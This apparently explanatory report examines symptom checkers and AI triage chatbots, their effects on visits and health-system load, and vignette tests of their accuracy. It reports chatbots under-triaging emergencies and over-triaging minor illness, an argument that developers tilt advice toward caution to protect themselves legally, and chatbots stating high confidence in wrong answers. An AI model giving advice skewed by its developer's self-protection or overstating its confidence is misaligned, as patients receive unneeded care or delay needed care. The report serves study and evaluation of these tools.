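# Symptom checkers and AI triage: their effects on care-seeking, health anxiety and health system load

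## What symptom checkers and AI triage tools do, and why health systems adopt them

A symptom checker is a website or app that asks structured questions about a person's symptoms and returns possible causes, advice on where to seek care, or both. Many people now ask a chatbot about their symptoms, which here means a program built on a large language model that answers health questions in free conversation. Either one is an "AI triage tool" when it advises a patient on what level of care to seek and how urgently.

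Triage means sorting patients by how soon they need care and from whom, often before they have a diagnosis. Nurses do it in emergency departments, and call handlers do it on telephone advice lines. They assign each patient a level of care, which may be self-care at home, a pharmacist, a family doctor (in Britain a general practitioner, or GP), a specialist or the emergency department, usually with a time limit for seeking it.

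Britain's National Health Service (NHS) publishes these levels for many common complaints. On its *Sore throat* page, the NHS first advises rest and fluids, since most sore throats clear up within a week. People who want help can see a pharmacist, and those whose throat has not improved after a week should see a GP. Anyone who has a very high temperature, or feels hot, cold or shivery, should get an urgent GP appointment or advice from 111, the NHS line for urgent problems that are not emergencies. Anyone who is drooling, breathing noisily or unable to swallow needs an ambulance or the emergency department. An adult who has had a sore throat and a fever for two days therefore belongs somewhere between the pharmacist and the urgent appointment, depending on how high the fever is and what else is wrong. Each type of tool uses a different method to place that patient.

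### Symptom checkers: fixed rules and probabilities

NHS 111 Online, which serves only England, follows fixed rules. According to Healthwatch Brighton and Hove's *NHS 111 Online* (2019), a guide from a local patients' body, users enter their age, sex, postcode and main symptom, then answer a series of questions. The NHS says the service covers about 120 topics and handles one symptom at a time, so a patient with a sore throat and a fever has to pick the more troublesome one.

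The website runs on the same rules as the 111 telephone line. NHS Pathways' *How it works* describes the order in which call handlers ask the questions. They first ask about consciousness, breathing, choking and fits, and if an answer is serious enough, they send an ambulance without asking anything more. They then ask about the main symptom, with each answer determining the next question, until the caller reaches an endpoint, which is a level of care with a time frame, not a diagnosis. Because questions about dangerous possibilities come early, being asked many questions is generally a good sign.

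*Pharmacy First Sore Throat Service* (HSC Business Services Organisation, 2024), a Northern Ireland checklist separate from 111, is an example of such rules for sore throat. It lists yes-or-no questions for GP practices, including whether the patient is under five, whether the symptoms have lasted more than 14 days, and whether the patient has difficulty breathing, drooling, a muffled voice or confusion. Staff may send the patient to a pharmacist only if every answer is no. Such rules are easy to inspect but blunt, since a sore throat on its fifteenth day rules out a pharmacist referral just as drooling does.

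The NHS's *Check your symptoms* page lists the possible outcomes of using 111 Online, which range from calling 999 to self-care. The service might advise someone with a sore throat and fever to see a pharmacist, contact their GP surgery or accept a callback from a nurse. It cannot book the GP appointment, so the patient has to do that. Patients who accept a callback join the same queue as people who telephoned, so some online sessions still create work for clinicians.

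Ada, an app from the Berlin company Ada Health, relies on probabilities. *Novel Methods in the Surveillance of Influenza-Like Illness in Germany*, by Cawley, Bergey and colleagues (2021), who all worked for the company, describes what the user sees. The app takes some basic medical history, then says "Let's start with the symptom that's troubling you the most" and asks about any other symptoms, so a patient can enter both a sore throat and a fever. It then asks further questions in the form "Do you have symptom x?", which the user can answer with "yes", "no" or "I don't know". It also asks anyone who reports a fever about their temperature. Finally, it lists up to five possible causes and advises on the next step, such as managing the illness at home or seeing a doctor.

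*Patients' Utilization and Perception of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Symptom Assessment* (Miller, Gilbert and colleagues, 2020) describes how a symptom checker works. Doctors at the company that makes it have built models of diseases and their symptoms from the medical literature. The software starts with a probability for each disease based on how common it is. After every answer, it updates these probabilities using a Bayesian network, which represents how each disease affects the likelihood of different symptoms. It then chooses the next question based on how much information the answer is expected to provide.

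Suppose, using invented numbers, that a patient has either a viral infection (80% likely) or a bacterial one (20%), and that 70% of viral patients have a cough but only 30% of bacterial patients do. The chance of having a viral infection without a cough is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and the chance of having a bacterial infection without one is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. If the patient has no cough, the probability of a bacterial infection therefore rises to 0.14 / 0.38, or about 37%. If the patient has a cough, it falls to about 10%. Asking about cough is more useful than asking about pain on swallowing if 90% of both groups have that pain, because either answer would leave the estimate at 20%. The real system does this on a much larger scale, with more than 10,000 symptoms and attributes and over 3,600 conditions, according to Ada Health's *How does Ada's reasoning engine work?*

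### General chatbots

ChatGPT bases its replies on the conversation rather than a fixed questionnaire. A patient might type that they have had a sore throat and a fever since Tuesday and ask whether to see a doctor. ChatGPT may first ask how high the fever is and whether the patient can swallow, or it may immediately suggest home remedies and list warning signs. Such immediate advice is conditional (see a doctor if the fever lasts, go to hospital if breathing becomes difficult), so the patient has to work out which condition applies. The assessment also has no set end, and the patient can add a detail, object to the advice, or ask again the next morning in different words.

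OpenAI launched a health version of ChatGPT for a small group of early users in January 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes it as a support for medical care that is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. The company nonetheless worked with more than 260 physicians on the model's answers, including on how urgently to encourage people to see a clinician, which is effectively triage. In July 2026 the company began opening the feature to all adult users in the United States. The chatbot can draw on connected medical records and data from Apple's health app with the user's permission, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026).

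Medical records could be useful even in assessing a sore throat. The NHS advises people with a sore throat to get an urgent appointment if diabetes or chemotherapy has weakened their immune system. A symptom checker has to ask about this, while a chatbot with access to the patient's records may already have the answer. Users can also ask the chatbot health questions without connecting their records, but then it has only the information they think to mention.

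### Tools inside a provider's app

Some health care providers offer advice and appointment booking in the same tool. Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, uses one called the Intelligent Navigator in Southern California. Nguyen, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that the region's medical group, which serves 4.9 million patients, added it to its patient portal in October 2024.

*Intuitive AI portal "drives" patients where they need to go* (Lubell, 2026) describes a portal where patients explain their problem in their own words. The software checks the text for high-risk conditions, takes in demographic data and clinical guidelines, and recommends options such as a video visit, a phone visit or an exchange of messages. In *Transforming the patient navigation experience starts at the digital front door*, Khang Nguyen, who led the development, gives chest pain as an example of a problem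 that bypasses booking and goes straight to a nurse. A patient with a sore throat, a fever and no alarming signs would more likely get a choice of visits.

The session counts as complete when the patient selects a care option, and the developers report the rate of successful bookings among their results. This rate is a sensible measure of a booking system, but it doesn't show whether patients needed the appointments.

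Amazon's primary care company, One Medical, added an assistant called Health AI to its app in January 2026, and Chain Store Age (2026) reports that Amazon began offering it to customers more widely that March. Amazon says the assistant gives guidance on symptoms, helps members choose between a virtual visit, an in-person appointment and urgent care, and can book the appointment, often for the same or next day. The patient with the sore throat could describe the symptoms and book a visit in one conversation, whereas a user of 111 Online still has to contact the surgery.

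The types overlap in practice. According to Sutter Health's *AI Symptom Checker ADA*, the Californian provider put Ada on its website and in its patient portal. Some people therefore use Ada's probabilistic questionnaire as a standalone app, while others use it as the entry point to a particular health system.

### Wrong advice and changed demand

Research on these tools covers two kinds of error. Over-triage is advice to seek more care, or more urgent care, than the case needs, and under-triage is the reverse. Deamant's *Health and Economic Impacts of AI Symptom Checkers*, a 2025 review of studies with real users, cites a German user of the Ada app who had tonsillitis. The app recommended emergency care, though the patient was sure that a GP could prescribe the antibiotics. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes under-triage in a written test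 case of asthma. ChatGPT Health identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting.

Both terms describe the advice, but the effect on the health system depends on what people then do and what they would have done without the tool. Substitution occurs when using the tool replaces a contact with a clinician that would otherwise have happened. Miller and colleagues had patients in a South London GP waiting room use Ada before their consultations, and 23 of the 494 who answered the question said it had changed their minds from wanting a GP to looking after themselves at home. These would have been substitutions if the patients had used the app at home and stayed there, but they were already at the practice and saw the doctor as planned. Added demand is a contact with a clinician that would not have happened without the tool. For example, someone who would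 have waited out a two-day sore throat adds a visit if they enter it into an app, are advised to see a GP and book an appointment.

The effect of over-triage on demand depends on adherence, meaning whether people do what the tool advised. The patient with tonsillitis thought the advice excessive, and a person who disregards such advice does not add to the emergency department's load.

### Relief or extra load

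Some of the strongest claims that symptom checkers ease the load on health systems come from the companies that make them. Ada Health states on its *Research and Publications* page that its app could take pressure off emergency departments if people used it at home and went to less urgent care instead. Ada co-founder Claire Novorol told Fortune (2024) that the system helps "eliminate inefficiencies in the patient journey". Miller and colleagues, three of whom worked for Ada, list the hoped-for benefits in more detail: patients with minor illness look after themselves, doctors have less work, less telephone triage is needed, and patients save the three hours that an average visit takes.

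People who run or study overstretched services hope these tools will ease the load. Healthwatch Brighton and Hove presents 111 Online as a way to help with rising demand on the telephone line, and the NHS also plans AI triage in its own app. *Comparison of Two Symptom Checkers (Ada and Symptoma) in the Emergency Department*, a study at University Hospital Erlangen in Germany, describes crowded departments with growing numbers of nonurgent patients and suggests that symptom checkers might improve patient flow.

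Other adopters have different aims. Sutter Health promises the right care in the right place at the right time. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) focuses on access, reporting that seven in ten health conversations on ChatGPT take place outside clinic hours and that many users live more than half an hour's drive from a hospital. Both aims can be met without reducing visits, and a tool that reaches people who had been going without care, or makes booking easier, may well increase them.

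It is mainly academic researchers who expect symptom checkers to add to the load on health systems, but some practising doctors at least doubt that the tools will reduce it. Deamant's review collects the arguments. Developers put safety first and have good reason to set a low threshold for advising people to see a doctor, since a missed emergency can kill while a needless visit wastes time. German Ada users in one of the reviewed studies generally meant to have a physician confirm or reject the app's results, so they used it in addition to a visit. Anxious people may also enter symptoms repeatedly, find new things to fear and go to a clinic unnecessarily. In an Italian study that Deamant cites, only about a third of the GPs whose patients had tried a symptom checker expected such tools to reduce unnecessary visits.

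The waiting-room study offers limited support for the hope that symptom checkers will relieve demand on health services. Of the patients who answered, 86% said that Ada had not changed their decision about what to do next, and about 13% said that they would have chosen something less intensive, such as a pharmacist, self-care or a later appointment. Six people said that they would have gone to the emergency department instead of the GP. Miller and colleagues point out that people minutes away from seeing a doctor are already committed to doing so, so the study may understate the app's influence on people at home. The study also relied on patients' predictions of their own behaviour, which nobody observed.

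Even an exact count of visits would not show which side is right, because an avoided visit may have been necessary and an added one may catch a disease. Deamant describes a 63-year-old man who developed vision problems after surgery, received non-emergency advice from ChatGPT and, partly for that reason, waited 24 hours before calling an ambulance. The emergency department suspected a transient ischaemic attack, or mini-stroke. OpenAI describes a woman in Indonesia whose family blamed her sudden loss of vision on fatigue until ChatGPT's reply to her daughter warned of a possible stroke. She measured her blood pressure, which was dangerously high, and went to hospital. OpenAI chose that story to promote its product, and neither case shows how often such things happen. But a count of visits would treat the man's day at home as a reduction in load on the health system and the woman's trip to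 hospital as an increase. Deamant's framework avoids this problem by comparing the care a patient needs with the care the tool advises, so that sending a sick person to hospital and keeping a well person at home both count as successes. If a tool keeps ten people with colds out of the surgery and sends in ten others who would have ignored a serious illness, all twenty are better off even though the number of visits stays the same.

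## How the same advice can lower or raise the number of visits

Most symptoms never reach a clinician. Elliott, McAteer and Hannaford (2011), in *Revisiting the symptom iceberg in today's primary care*, sent a questionnaire to 8,000 adults aged 18 to 60 at 20 general practices across the UK. It asked which of 25 symptoms they had experienced in the past two weeks and what they did about each one. Respondents reported 7,994 symptoms. They did nothing about 49% of them, took an over-the-counter medicine for 25%, and consulted a primary care professional about 12%, usually a GP (8%). People with a sore throat mostly did nothing (44%) or took an over-the-counter medicine (43%), and 7% consulted a GP. Even chest pain led to a GP consultation in only 16% of cases. These percentages are approximate, because only about a third of the sample gave complete answers and some people may have seen a doctor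 after the two weeks.

Because so many symptoms go untreated, a small change in how people respond to them can have a large effect on GPs. If the respondents had seen a GP about just 1% of the symptoms they hadn't taken to one, GPs would have heard about 11% more symptoms.

Counting people instead of symptoms gives higher figures, because one person often has several symptoms at once. In *Self-reported symptoms and healthcare seeking in the general population*, Elnegaard, Andersen and colleagues (2015) surveyed 49,706 Danish adults about 44 symptoms. About nine in ten had experienced at least one in the past four weeks, and 37% had contacted their GP about at least one. In *The Ecology of Medical Care Revisited*, Green, Fryer and colleagues (2001) estimated that out of 1,000 people in the United States, in an average month, 800 have symptoms, 327 consider seeking medical care and 217 visit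 a doctor's office. The first figure comes from old health diaries, the second from a telephone poll and the third from a national survey of medical spending, so the 217 are not a subset of the 327.

The untreated share also depends on the health system. In Austria, where patients have unregulated access to services, *Unregulated access to health-care services is associated with overutilization* reports that 65% of people had a health complaint in a month and 46% received some form of care. *The ecology of medical care in Shanghai* (Xiong, Cao and Luo, 2021) found that 44.4% of residents reported being sick in a month and 28.8% went to a medical institution. Both places seem to have less untreated illness than the United States, though the surveys defined illness and care differently.

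More recent British figures are lower still. *What are the demographic predictors and barriers to self-care engagement* (El-Osta, Altalib and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 online survey of 3,255 adults, who consulted a GP for 2.1% of common symptoms and any professional for 5.3%. They found the survey through social media and professional networks, so the figures can't show that consultations have fallen nationally.

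People who look up a symptom are probably more worried about it than people who ignore it, so users of an AI triage tool are not a random sample of people with symptoms. But a free tool on a phone can reach many people who did not intend to see a clinician, and its advice can only raise their number of visits or leave it unchanged.

### A simple model

Some users of a tool already plan to see a clinician, and the rest do not. Call the share who plan a visit *s*. After reading the advice, a fraction *d* of these people drop the visit, which is substitution. A fraction *e* of the others add a visit, which is added demand. The net change in visits per user is then

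(1 − s)e − sd

A negative result means fewer visits. The number of visits stays the same when e/d = s/(1 − s).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 15% of people planning a visit drop it (d = 0.15) and 10% of the others add one (e = 0.10). In one group, 1,000 people reach the tool through a GP surgery's website, and 70% of them were about to book an appointment. Another 2,000 people open it at home, and 20% of them were planning a visit.

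| | Surgery website (s = 0.7) | At home (s = 0.2) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Planned a visit | 700 | 400 | 1,100 |
| Dropped it | 105 | 60 | 165 |
| Had no plan to visit | 300 | 1,600 | 1,900 |
| Added a visit | 30 | 160 | 190 |
| Net change in visits | −75 | +100 | +25 |

Planners respond to the advice the same way in both groups, as do non-planners, and planners are more likely than non-planners to change their minds. Total visits still rise because most of the people at home had no visit to drop. With these values of *d* and *e*, visits fall only if more than 40% of users were already planning one. An evaluation on the surgery's website would show a fall in visits, but that fall could disappear if the surgery then advertised the same software to the whole town.

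The net change also depends on whether some visits only move to a different date. If a fifth of the 165 dropped visits happen later anyway because the illness persists, those 33 visits raise the net increase from 25 to 58. Some of the 190 added visits may also just be happening earlier. If a fifth of them would have happened the following week without the tool, 38 are not extra, and the net increase falls from 58 to 20.

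Some evidence on who uses care when it becomes more convenient comes from telehealth, in which patients consult a clinician remotely. Ashwood, Mehrotra and colleagues (2017) studied American insurance claims for acute respiratory illnesses from 2011 to 2013, using data on more than 300,000 patients. They estimated that 12% of visits to telehealth companies replaced a visit to another provider and 88% were new, and that spending on these illnesses rose by $45 a year per telehealth user. The $45 figure doesn't apply to symptom checkers, because a telehealth visit is a paid contact with a clinician and a symptom checker session is not, but the mix of users might be similar. If only 12% of a symptom checker's users were planning a visit, the values of *d* and *e* above would give 70 extra visits per 1,000 users.

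The London waiting-room study by Miller and colleagues could not have detected such an effect, because all its patients had already come for care (*s* was 1). About 5% of them switched to self-care in their answers. If *d* were the same among people at home, and 20% of those people were planning a visit, the tool would raise the number of visits if more than one in 80 of those not planning one decided to go.

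### What a count of visits leaves out

The model counts all visits equally, but an emergency department visit usually costs far more than a GP visit. Suppose it costs ten times as much, and that 20 of the 165 dropped visits in the example were to the emergency department, while all the other visits, dropped or added, were to GPs. The dropped visits would have cost as much as 345 GP visits and the added ones cost as much as 190, so spending falls even though there are 25 more visits. If instead 20 of the added visits were to the emergency department and all the dropped ones were to GPs, spending would rise by the equivalent of 205 GP visits. Redirecting a patient from the emergency department to a GP may be the most valuable thing a tool can do for a crowded hospital, but it does not change the number of visits.

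Advice from a symptom checker or chatbot can also create work that isn't counted as a visit. A patient who reads that a symptom might need a blood test may ask for one at an appointment that would have happened anyway. Another may send the practice a message with a chatbot's answer attached, and a doctor or nurse then has to read it and reply. The time this takes can cancel out the time saved by having fewer appointments.

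Under-triage can also create extra work later. A patient with early appendicitis who stays at home on a tool's advice avoids a GP visit, but may need an ambulance and a longer hospital stay two days later. A study that ended after the first day would record only the avoided visit.

A count of visits also doesn't show how many people with troublesome symptoms stay away from the doctor. *Incongruous consultation behaviour* (Elliott, McAteer and Hannaford, 2012) used the same UK survey to compare GP visits with people's own ratings of how severe each symptom was and how much it disrupted their lives. In 3.2% of cases, people consulted a GP about a low-impact symptom, and in 17.3% they had a high-impact symptom but did not consult a GP about it. The people in this second group were more likely to say that not wasting the GP's time was important to them. Deamant cites a survey in which 11% of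 people using Buoy, another symptom checker, had entered a symptom they would be too embarrassed to raise with their doctor. Some of the visits a tool adds may come from people like these.

But people's own ratings of a symptom's impact are a poor guide to medical need. About a quarter of the high-impact symptoms that people didn't take to their GP were tiredness or poor sleep, and many of those cases may not have needed a doctor. Nine of the 52 people with blood in their stool consulted a GP although they rated the symptom as low-impact, and few doctors would call those visits unnecessary. Elliott and colleagues avoid the word "inappropriate" because judging whether a visit was appropriate takes information that a questionnaire doesn't collect.

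### Why designers lean toward caution

A tool's advice depends partly on how likely an emergency is and partly on how its designers weigh missing an emergency against sending someone to hospital needlessly. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, express this weighting as a ratio. If missing an emergency is ten times as bad as a needless hospital visit, and a patient has a probability *p* of needing emergency care, the expected harm is 10*p* for keeping the patient at home and 1 − *p* for sending them to hospital. Hospital is the better choice when 10*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which happens when *p* is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. About ten in eleven patients just above that threshold will turn out not to have needed the trip, but by this standard it was still right to send them all.

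Developers have reason to set the line lower than that. A needless visit takes up the patient's afternoon and the insurer or health service pays for it, but a missed emergency can bring the developer a lawsuit and bad publicity. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) make this argument about diagnostic tests in *Directional AI Advice*, after finding that a chatbot at a Chinese hospital readily recommended them. They point out that OpenAI's published guidelines for its models, as they stood in 2025, listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm as an aim. Telling a user to see a doctor or have a test rarely creates that risk, whereas recommending a drug might.

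Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a health service would accept a ratio of 10 to 1, but the developer's exposure leads it to use 50 to 1. The developer's line is then 1 in 51, or about 2%. Patients whose chance of an emergency is between 2% and 9% go to hospital on the tool's advice, although the health service would rather they did not. In the model, a lower line reduces *d* and raises *e*, and both changes increase visits.

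Caution is often right. Yamin and colleagues note that hospital protocols for stroke, sepsis and acute heart problems deliberately accept false alarms to avoid missing a case. They also argue that no single ratio is correct, since a crowded city emergency department, a remote clinic and a parent with a sick child at midnight may each reasonably want a different one. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test of chatbot triage for primary care in Nigeria, varies its penalties with hospital capacity. Where hospitals have room for referrals, it gives a missed emergency a penalty of 50 and a needless referral only a small one. Where hospitals are nearly full, it gives the most excessive referrals a penalty of 8 and missed emergencies a more moderate penalty.

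How much caution makes sense also depends on who uses the tool. Imagine 10,000 users, of whom 100 have an emergency, and a tool that sends all 100 to hospital along with 10% of everyone else. That makes 990 needless trips. If catching one emergency is worth 10 needless trips, catching all 100 is worth 1,000, so the tool barely does better than sending nobody. If only 50 of the 10,000 have an emergency, the benefit halves to 500 while the needless trips rise slightly to 995. A rule that works well for people worried enough to ring an emergency line could therefore do more harm than good among people who check every sore throat. This comparison slightly overstates the harm, because some of the people making needless trips would have gone to hospital anyway.

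Commercial incentives can encourage or discourage caution. A company that sells its tool to an insurer by promising fewer visits has a reason to be less careful, while one that also sells appointments gains when users book them. Even an incentive to be cautious does not reliably make software cautious. The models that Yamin and colleagues tested on written cases mostly leaned toward safety, to very different degrees, but ChatGPT Health's published results on those cases leaned the other way. Each tool therefore has to be tested to find out which way it leans and how far.

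### What a study has to measure

To find out whether a tool raises or lowers the number of visits, researchers need to know which users would have sought care anyway, what users did after getting its advice, and what happened to similar people who didn't use it.

Researchers can ask people about their plans before showing them the advice, so that the advice doesn't influence the answer. But people don't always do what they plan. In the telephone poll that Green and colleagues used, only 66% of the Americans who considered seeking care in a given month visited a doctor's office that month. Suppose that 70 of the 700 planners in the surgery-website example would never have gone, and that all 70 were among the 105 who dropped their visit. The tool would then have prevented 35 visits instead of 105, and the net saving would fall from 75 visits to 5.

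Studies should track what people did afterwards using medical records or insurance claims that cover every provider they might have used. A surgery's own records would not show that a patient went to the emergency department across town. Follow-up has to be long enough to capture postponed visits and the consequences of under-triage. That might mean a few weeks for a sore throat and many months for a suspicious mole. The records should also show the type of visit, any tests and, if possible, the time staff spent on calls and messages.

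The comparison group matters because illnesses change on their own. Many people who use an app for a sore throat on Monday and plan to see a doctor on Thursday will recover by then and cancel the visit regardless of the app's advice, while others will get worse and go. People who chose not to use the tool make a poor comparison group because they probably differed from users in age, worry and severity of illness from the start. Random assignment deals with these differences, as long as the researchers count everyone they offered the tool to, including people who never opened it.

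Deamant's review, based on a literature search in June 2024, included nine studies of real users. Six of them recruited people in clinic waiting rooms. Few studies followed users up, none did so comprehensively, and comparisons with non-users were lacking.

A randomised trial with complete records would measure the net change directly, without estimates of *s*, *d* or *e*. But the net change can be small even when the tool affects many people. In the example with 3,000 users, the number of people making a visit rises from 1,100 to 1,125, or from 36.7% to 37.5%. A trial would need more than 50,000 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Among the surgery-website users alone, where the share making a visit falls from 70% to 62.5%, about 620 in each arm would be enough. If researchers record people's plans at the start and report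 planners and non-planners separately, they can also estimate *d* and *e*. A health service whose users have different plans can then use those estimates to work out what the same tool might do there.

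## Tests on written cases: the tools alone, and people using them

Most tests of AI triage tools involve no patients. Researchers write a short case, called a vignette, agree on the level of care it needs, enter it into a tool and compare the tool's advice with their own answer. Vignettes let them test rare emergencies without endangering anyone and give every tool the same problem. The results show how often a tool errs and in which direction. But the patient in a vignette has no plan to see a doctor and never goes to one, so these tests cannot measure whether a tool replaces doctor's visits or leads to extra ones.

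### How researchers fix the correct level of care

The correct answer for each case is a judgement, usually by doctors. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies and recorded how each one set its correct answers. Most often, two or more physicians rated every case independently and then discussed the ones they disagreed on. In other studies, a panel decided together from the start, the physicians who wrote the study set the answers themselves, or a single triage nurse did.

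Doctors would probably agree on self-care for a 25-year-old with a two-day sore throat, a mild fever and no trouble swallowing. If the sore throat had lasted eight days, some might recommend a pharmacist and others a GP. Researchers can rewrite such a case until the doctors agree, or accept either answer as correct. Rewriting makes the answer key more reliable but removes the kind of doubt that leads people to consult a symptom checker.

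Kopka and colleagues found a high or unclear risk of bias in 17 of the 19 studies, most often because the cases were invented and clear-cut. Only five studies used real patients' cases. The number of triage levels varied from two to six, which affects the score because random guessing gets half the answers right with two levels and a sixth with six.

### Symptom checkers, language models and laypeople

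In 2015, Semigran and colleagues published the first influential audit. They ran 45 vignettes through 23 symptom checkers and found a median triage accuracy of 59.1%. *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* reports that a 2020 repeat with 22 apps and the same vignettes found a median of 55.8%. The mix of errors changed more than the accuracy. The 2015 tools made 2.8 over-triage errors for each under-triage error, while the 2020 tools made 1.1 and missed more than 40% of emergencies. Tools with nearly the same accuracy could therefore affect demand quite differently.

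The 2025 review compared symptom checkers, language models and unaided laypeople. Individual symptom checkers scored between 11.5% and 90.0%, and individual language models between 57.8% and 76.0%. The studies of laypeople reported averages between 47.3% and 62.4%. The table gives average accuracy for three levels of care, with the range across studies in brackets.

| Correct level | Symptom checkers | Language models | Laypeople |
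|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 74.5% (57–100%) | 66.7% (50–87%) | 67.9% (58–79%) |
| Non-emergency | 69.7% (55–83%) | 94.1% (87–100%) | 70.8% (68–73%) |
| Self-care | 42.1% (0–74%) | 10.8% (6–17%) | 35.6% (25–47%) |

The overall score depends heavily on the mix of cases. With equal numbers of each type, the averages in the table would give symptom checkers 62%, laypeople 58% and language models 57%. If 60% of the cases were non-emergencies and the other two types made up 20% each, the same averages would put language models first with 72%, ahead of symptom checkers (65%) and laypeople (63%).

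The self-care row matters most for the number of visits. A tool that almost never advises self-care gives people little reason to cancel an appointment, even if it is good at spotting strokes. The language models in the review were GPT-4 and others from the same period or earlier, which newer models have since superseded, and their self-care figure comes from only two studies. The symptom checkers varied so much that an average is a poor guide to any one of them. Even a single app, Symptomate, scored from 11.5% to 77.8% depending on the study.

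Laypeople are a useful comparison because a tool that assesses cases less accurately than its users can do little to improve their judgments. In *Benchmarking Triage Capability of Symptom Checkers Against That of Medical Laypersons*, 91 American adults assessed 45 cases, and most of them did better than ten of the 15 symptom checkers that had been tested on the same cases.

### ChatGPT Health at its launch

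Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested ChatGPT Health from 9 to 11 January 2026, days after its launch, when it ran on OpenAI's gpt-5-mini model. They wrote 30 scenarios, each in one version with only symptoms and medical history and another that added objective data such as vital signs, examination findings and laboratory results. Three physicians independently classified the 60 cases by urgency, using published guidelines, and then agreed on the answers. For half the cases, they accepted either of two neighbouring urgency levels.

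The researchers also varied the patient's race and gender, whether there was an obstacle to getting care (such as a lack of insurance), and whether the message included a remark playing the symptoms down, for example from a relative. Two options for each of these four features made 16 conditions per case and 960 answers in total. Every message told the chatbot to use only the information provided and to pick one of four levels, even if it would normally ask questions first. These are the results for the 30 cases that had a single correct answer:

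| Correct level | Answers | Correct | Too little care | Too much care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
| Doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| Doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| Emergency department now | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

Of the 480 answers, 119 advised too much care and 43 too little. If real patients had followed this advice, at least 35 who could have waited a day or two would have gone to the emergency department, and 33 who needed to go there at once would not have. The department would have seen about the same number of patients, but many of them would have been the wrong people. Doctors' offices would have been busier, because 83 answers told people to seek care when they could have stayed at home.

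Both headline figures depend on very few scenarios. The 52% comes from two cases. The chatbot under-triaged an asthma attack in 28 of 32 answers and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood) in 5 of 32. During peer review, the researchers added four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta), and the chatbot got all 128 answers right. Across all six emergencies, it under-triaged in 17% of answers. Because the researchers chose which conditions to include, neither percentage estimates how often the chatbot would miss a real emergency.

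The 65% comes from four scenarios. The chatbot advised medical care in 31 of 32 answers about a young adult with rectal bleeding and 19 of 32 about blood in the urine after exercise. Many doctors would consider an appointment for unexplained bleeding worthwhile, even if guidelines support waiting at home in these cases. The sore throat with a mild fever is a clearer case of over-triage. The chatbot sent this patient to a doctor in 13 of 16 answers when the message described only symptoms and history, but never when it also included objective data. Across all four scenarios, the over-triage rate was 95% without objective data and 34% with it. Someone at home with a sore throat might have a thermometer but is unlikely to have examination findings or blood results, so the higher figure is probably closer to what users would get.

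In borderline cases, the chatbot's advice shifted in 13.3% of answers when the case included a remark playing down the symptoms, and in 3.3% when it did not. In clear-cut urgent cases and emergencies, such remarks made no statistically significant difference to under-triage. Race, gender and obstacles to care had no statistically significant effect in either group of cases.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design of the chatbot test was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". OpenAI also told Medical Economics that the chatbot is meant for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and told Pulse, a magazine for British GPs, that it continually updates the model. Some of the journal's reviewers had similar concerns. In the published *Peer Review File*, one wrote that real patients would not phrase their messages this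 way and that the chatbot might answer differently if allowed to use its own words. The same reviewer pointed out that the 16 conditions barely changed the advice, so 960 answers did not amount to 960 separate tests. The researchers replied that their descriptions were complete and well organised, so the chatbot was unlikely to do better with real patients' incomplete messages.

### The same cases in a different format

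Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested these objections in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They ran the 60 cases, without the added variations, through six newer models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They could not test ChatGPT Health because OpenAI did not offer it in Australia, where they work.

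The six models gave an acceptable answer 82% of the time on the cases in their original wording and format, compared with 80% for ChatGPT Health on the same versions. The researchers then rewrote each case as a patient might put it, keeping all the facts. On these messages, the models were right 84% of the time when they had to reply with a single letter for the level of care, and 79% of the time when they could answer freely.

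The format mattered much more in the four emergency cases, which were two versions each of the asthma attack and the ketoacidosis. The models under-triaged 17% of these with the original format, 21% with patient-style messages and a single-letter reply, and 50% when they answered the same messages freely. All the free answers that counted as errors still advised seeing a doctor soon. For ketoacidosis without test results, a typical answer told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones immediately, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they could not check. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, two of the models tested, also converted each free answer to one of the four levels, and they often classed answers like this as "within 24–48 hours".

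Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment cannot fully establish how much of a high under-triage rate is due to the models and how much to the test. The models wrote new answers in each format, so when answering freely they may have given advice that was less urgent as well as harder to score. The researchers have withdrawn a broader claim, made in an earlier version of the paper, that natural conversation solves the problem. A physician who reviewed a sample of answers rated 20 of 23 as safe and did not accept that the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences, had to go to the emergency department.

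Conditional answers also make the effect on visits harder to predict. In about 60% of the free answers, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on something the patient still had to check or report. Two people with the same symptoms could read the same answer, and one might go to hospital while the other waited, because only one owned a glucose meter. A chatbot's stated confidence is unlikely to help them decide. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots rated their confidence as high in about 96% of answers, including all 23 in which they under-triaged an emergency.

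### Advice before questions

Conversation can improve a chatbot's advice only if the chatbot asks the right questions. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested whether 11 models do so. The researchers turned medical dialogues and patient messages into 500 cases in which the patient reveals information in up to three steps. At each step the model should either ask for more information, suggest self-care or monitoring, recommend non-urgent care, or recommend urgent care. The final test used 123 of the cases, with 269 steps.

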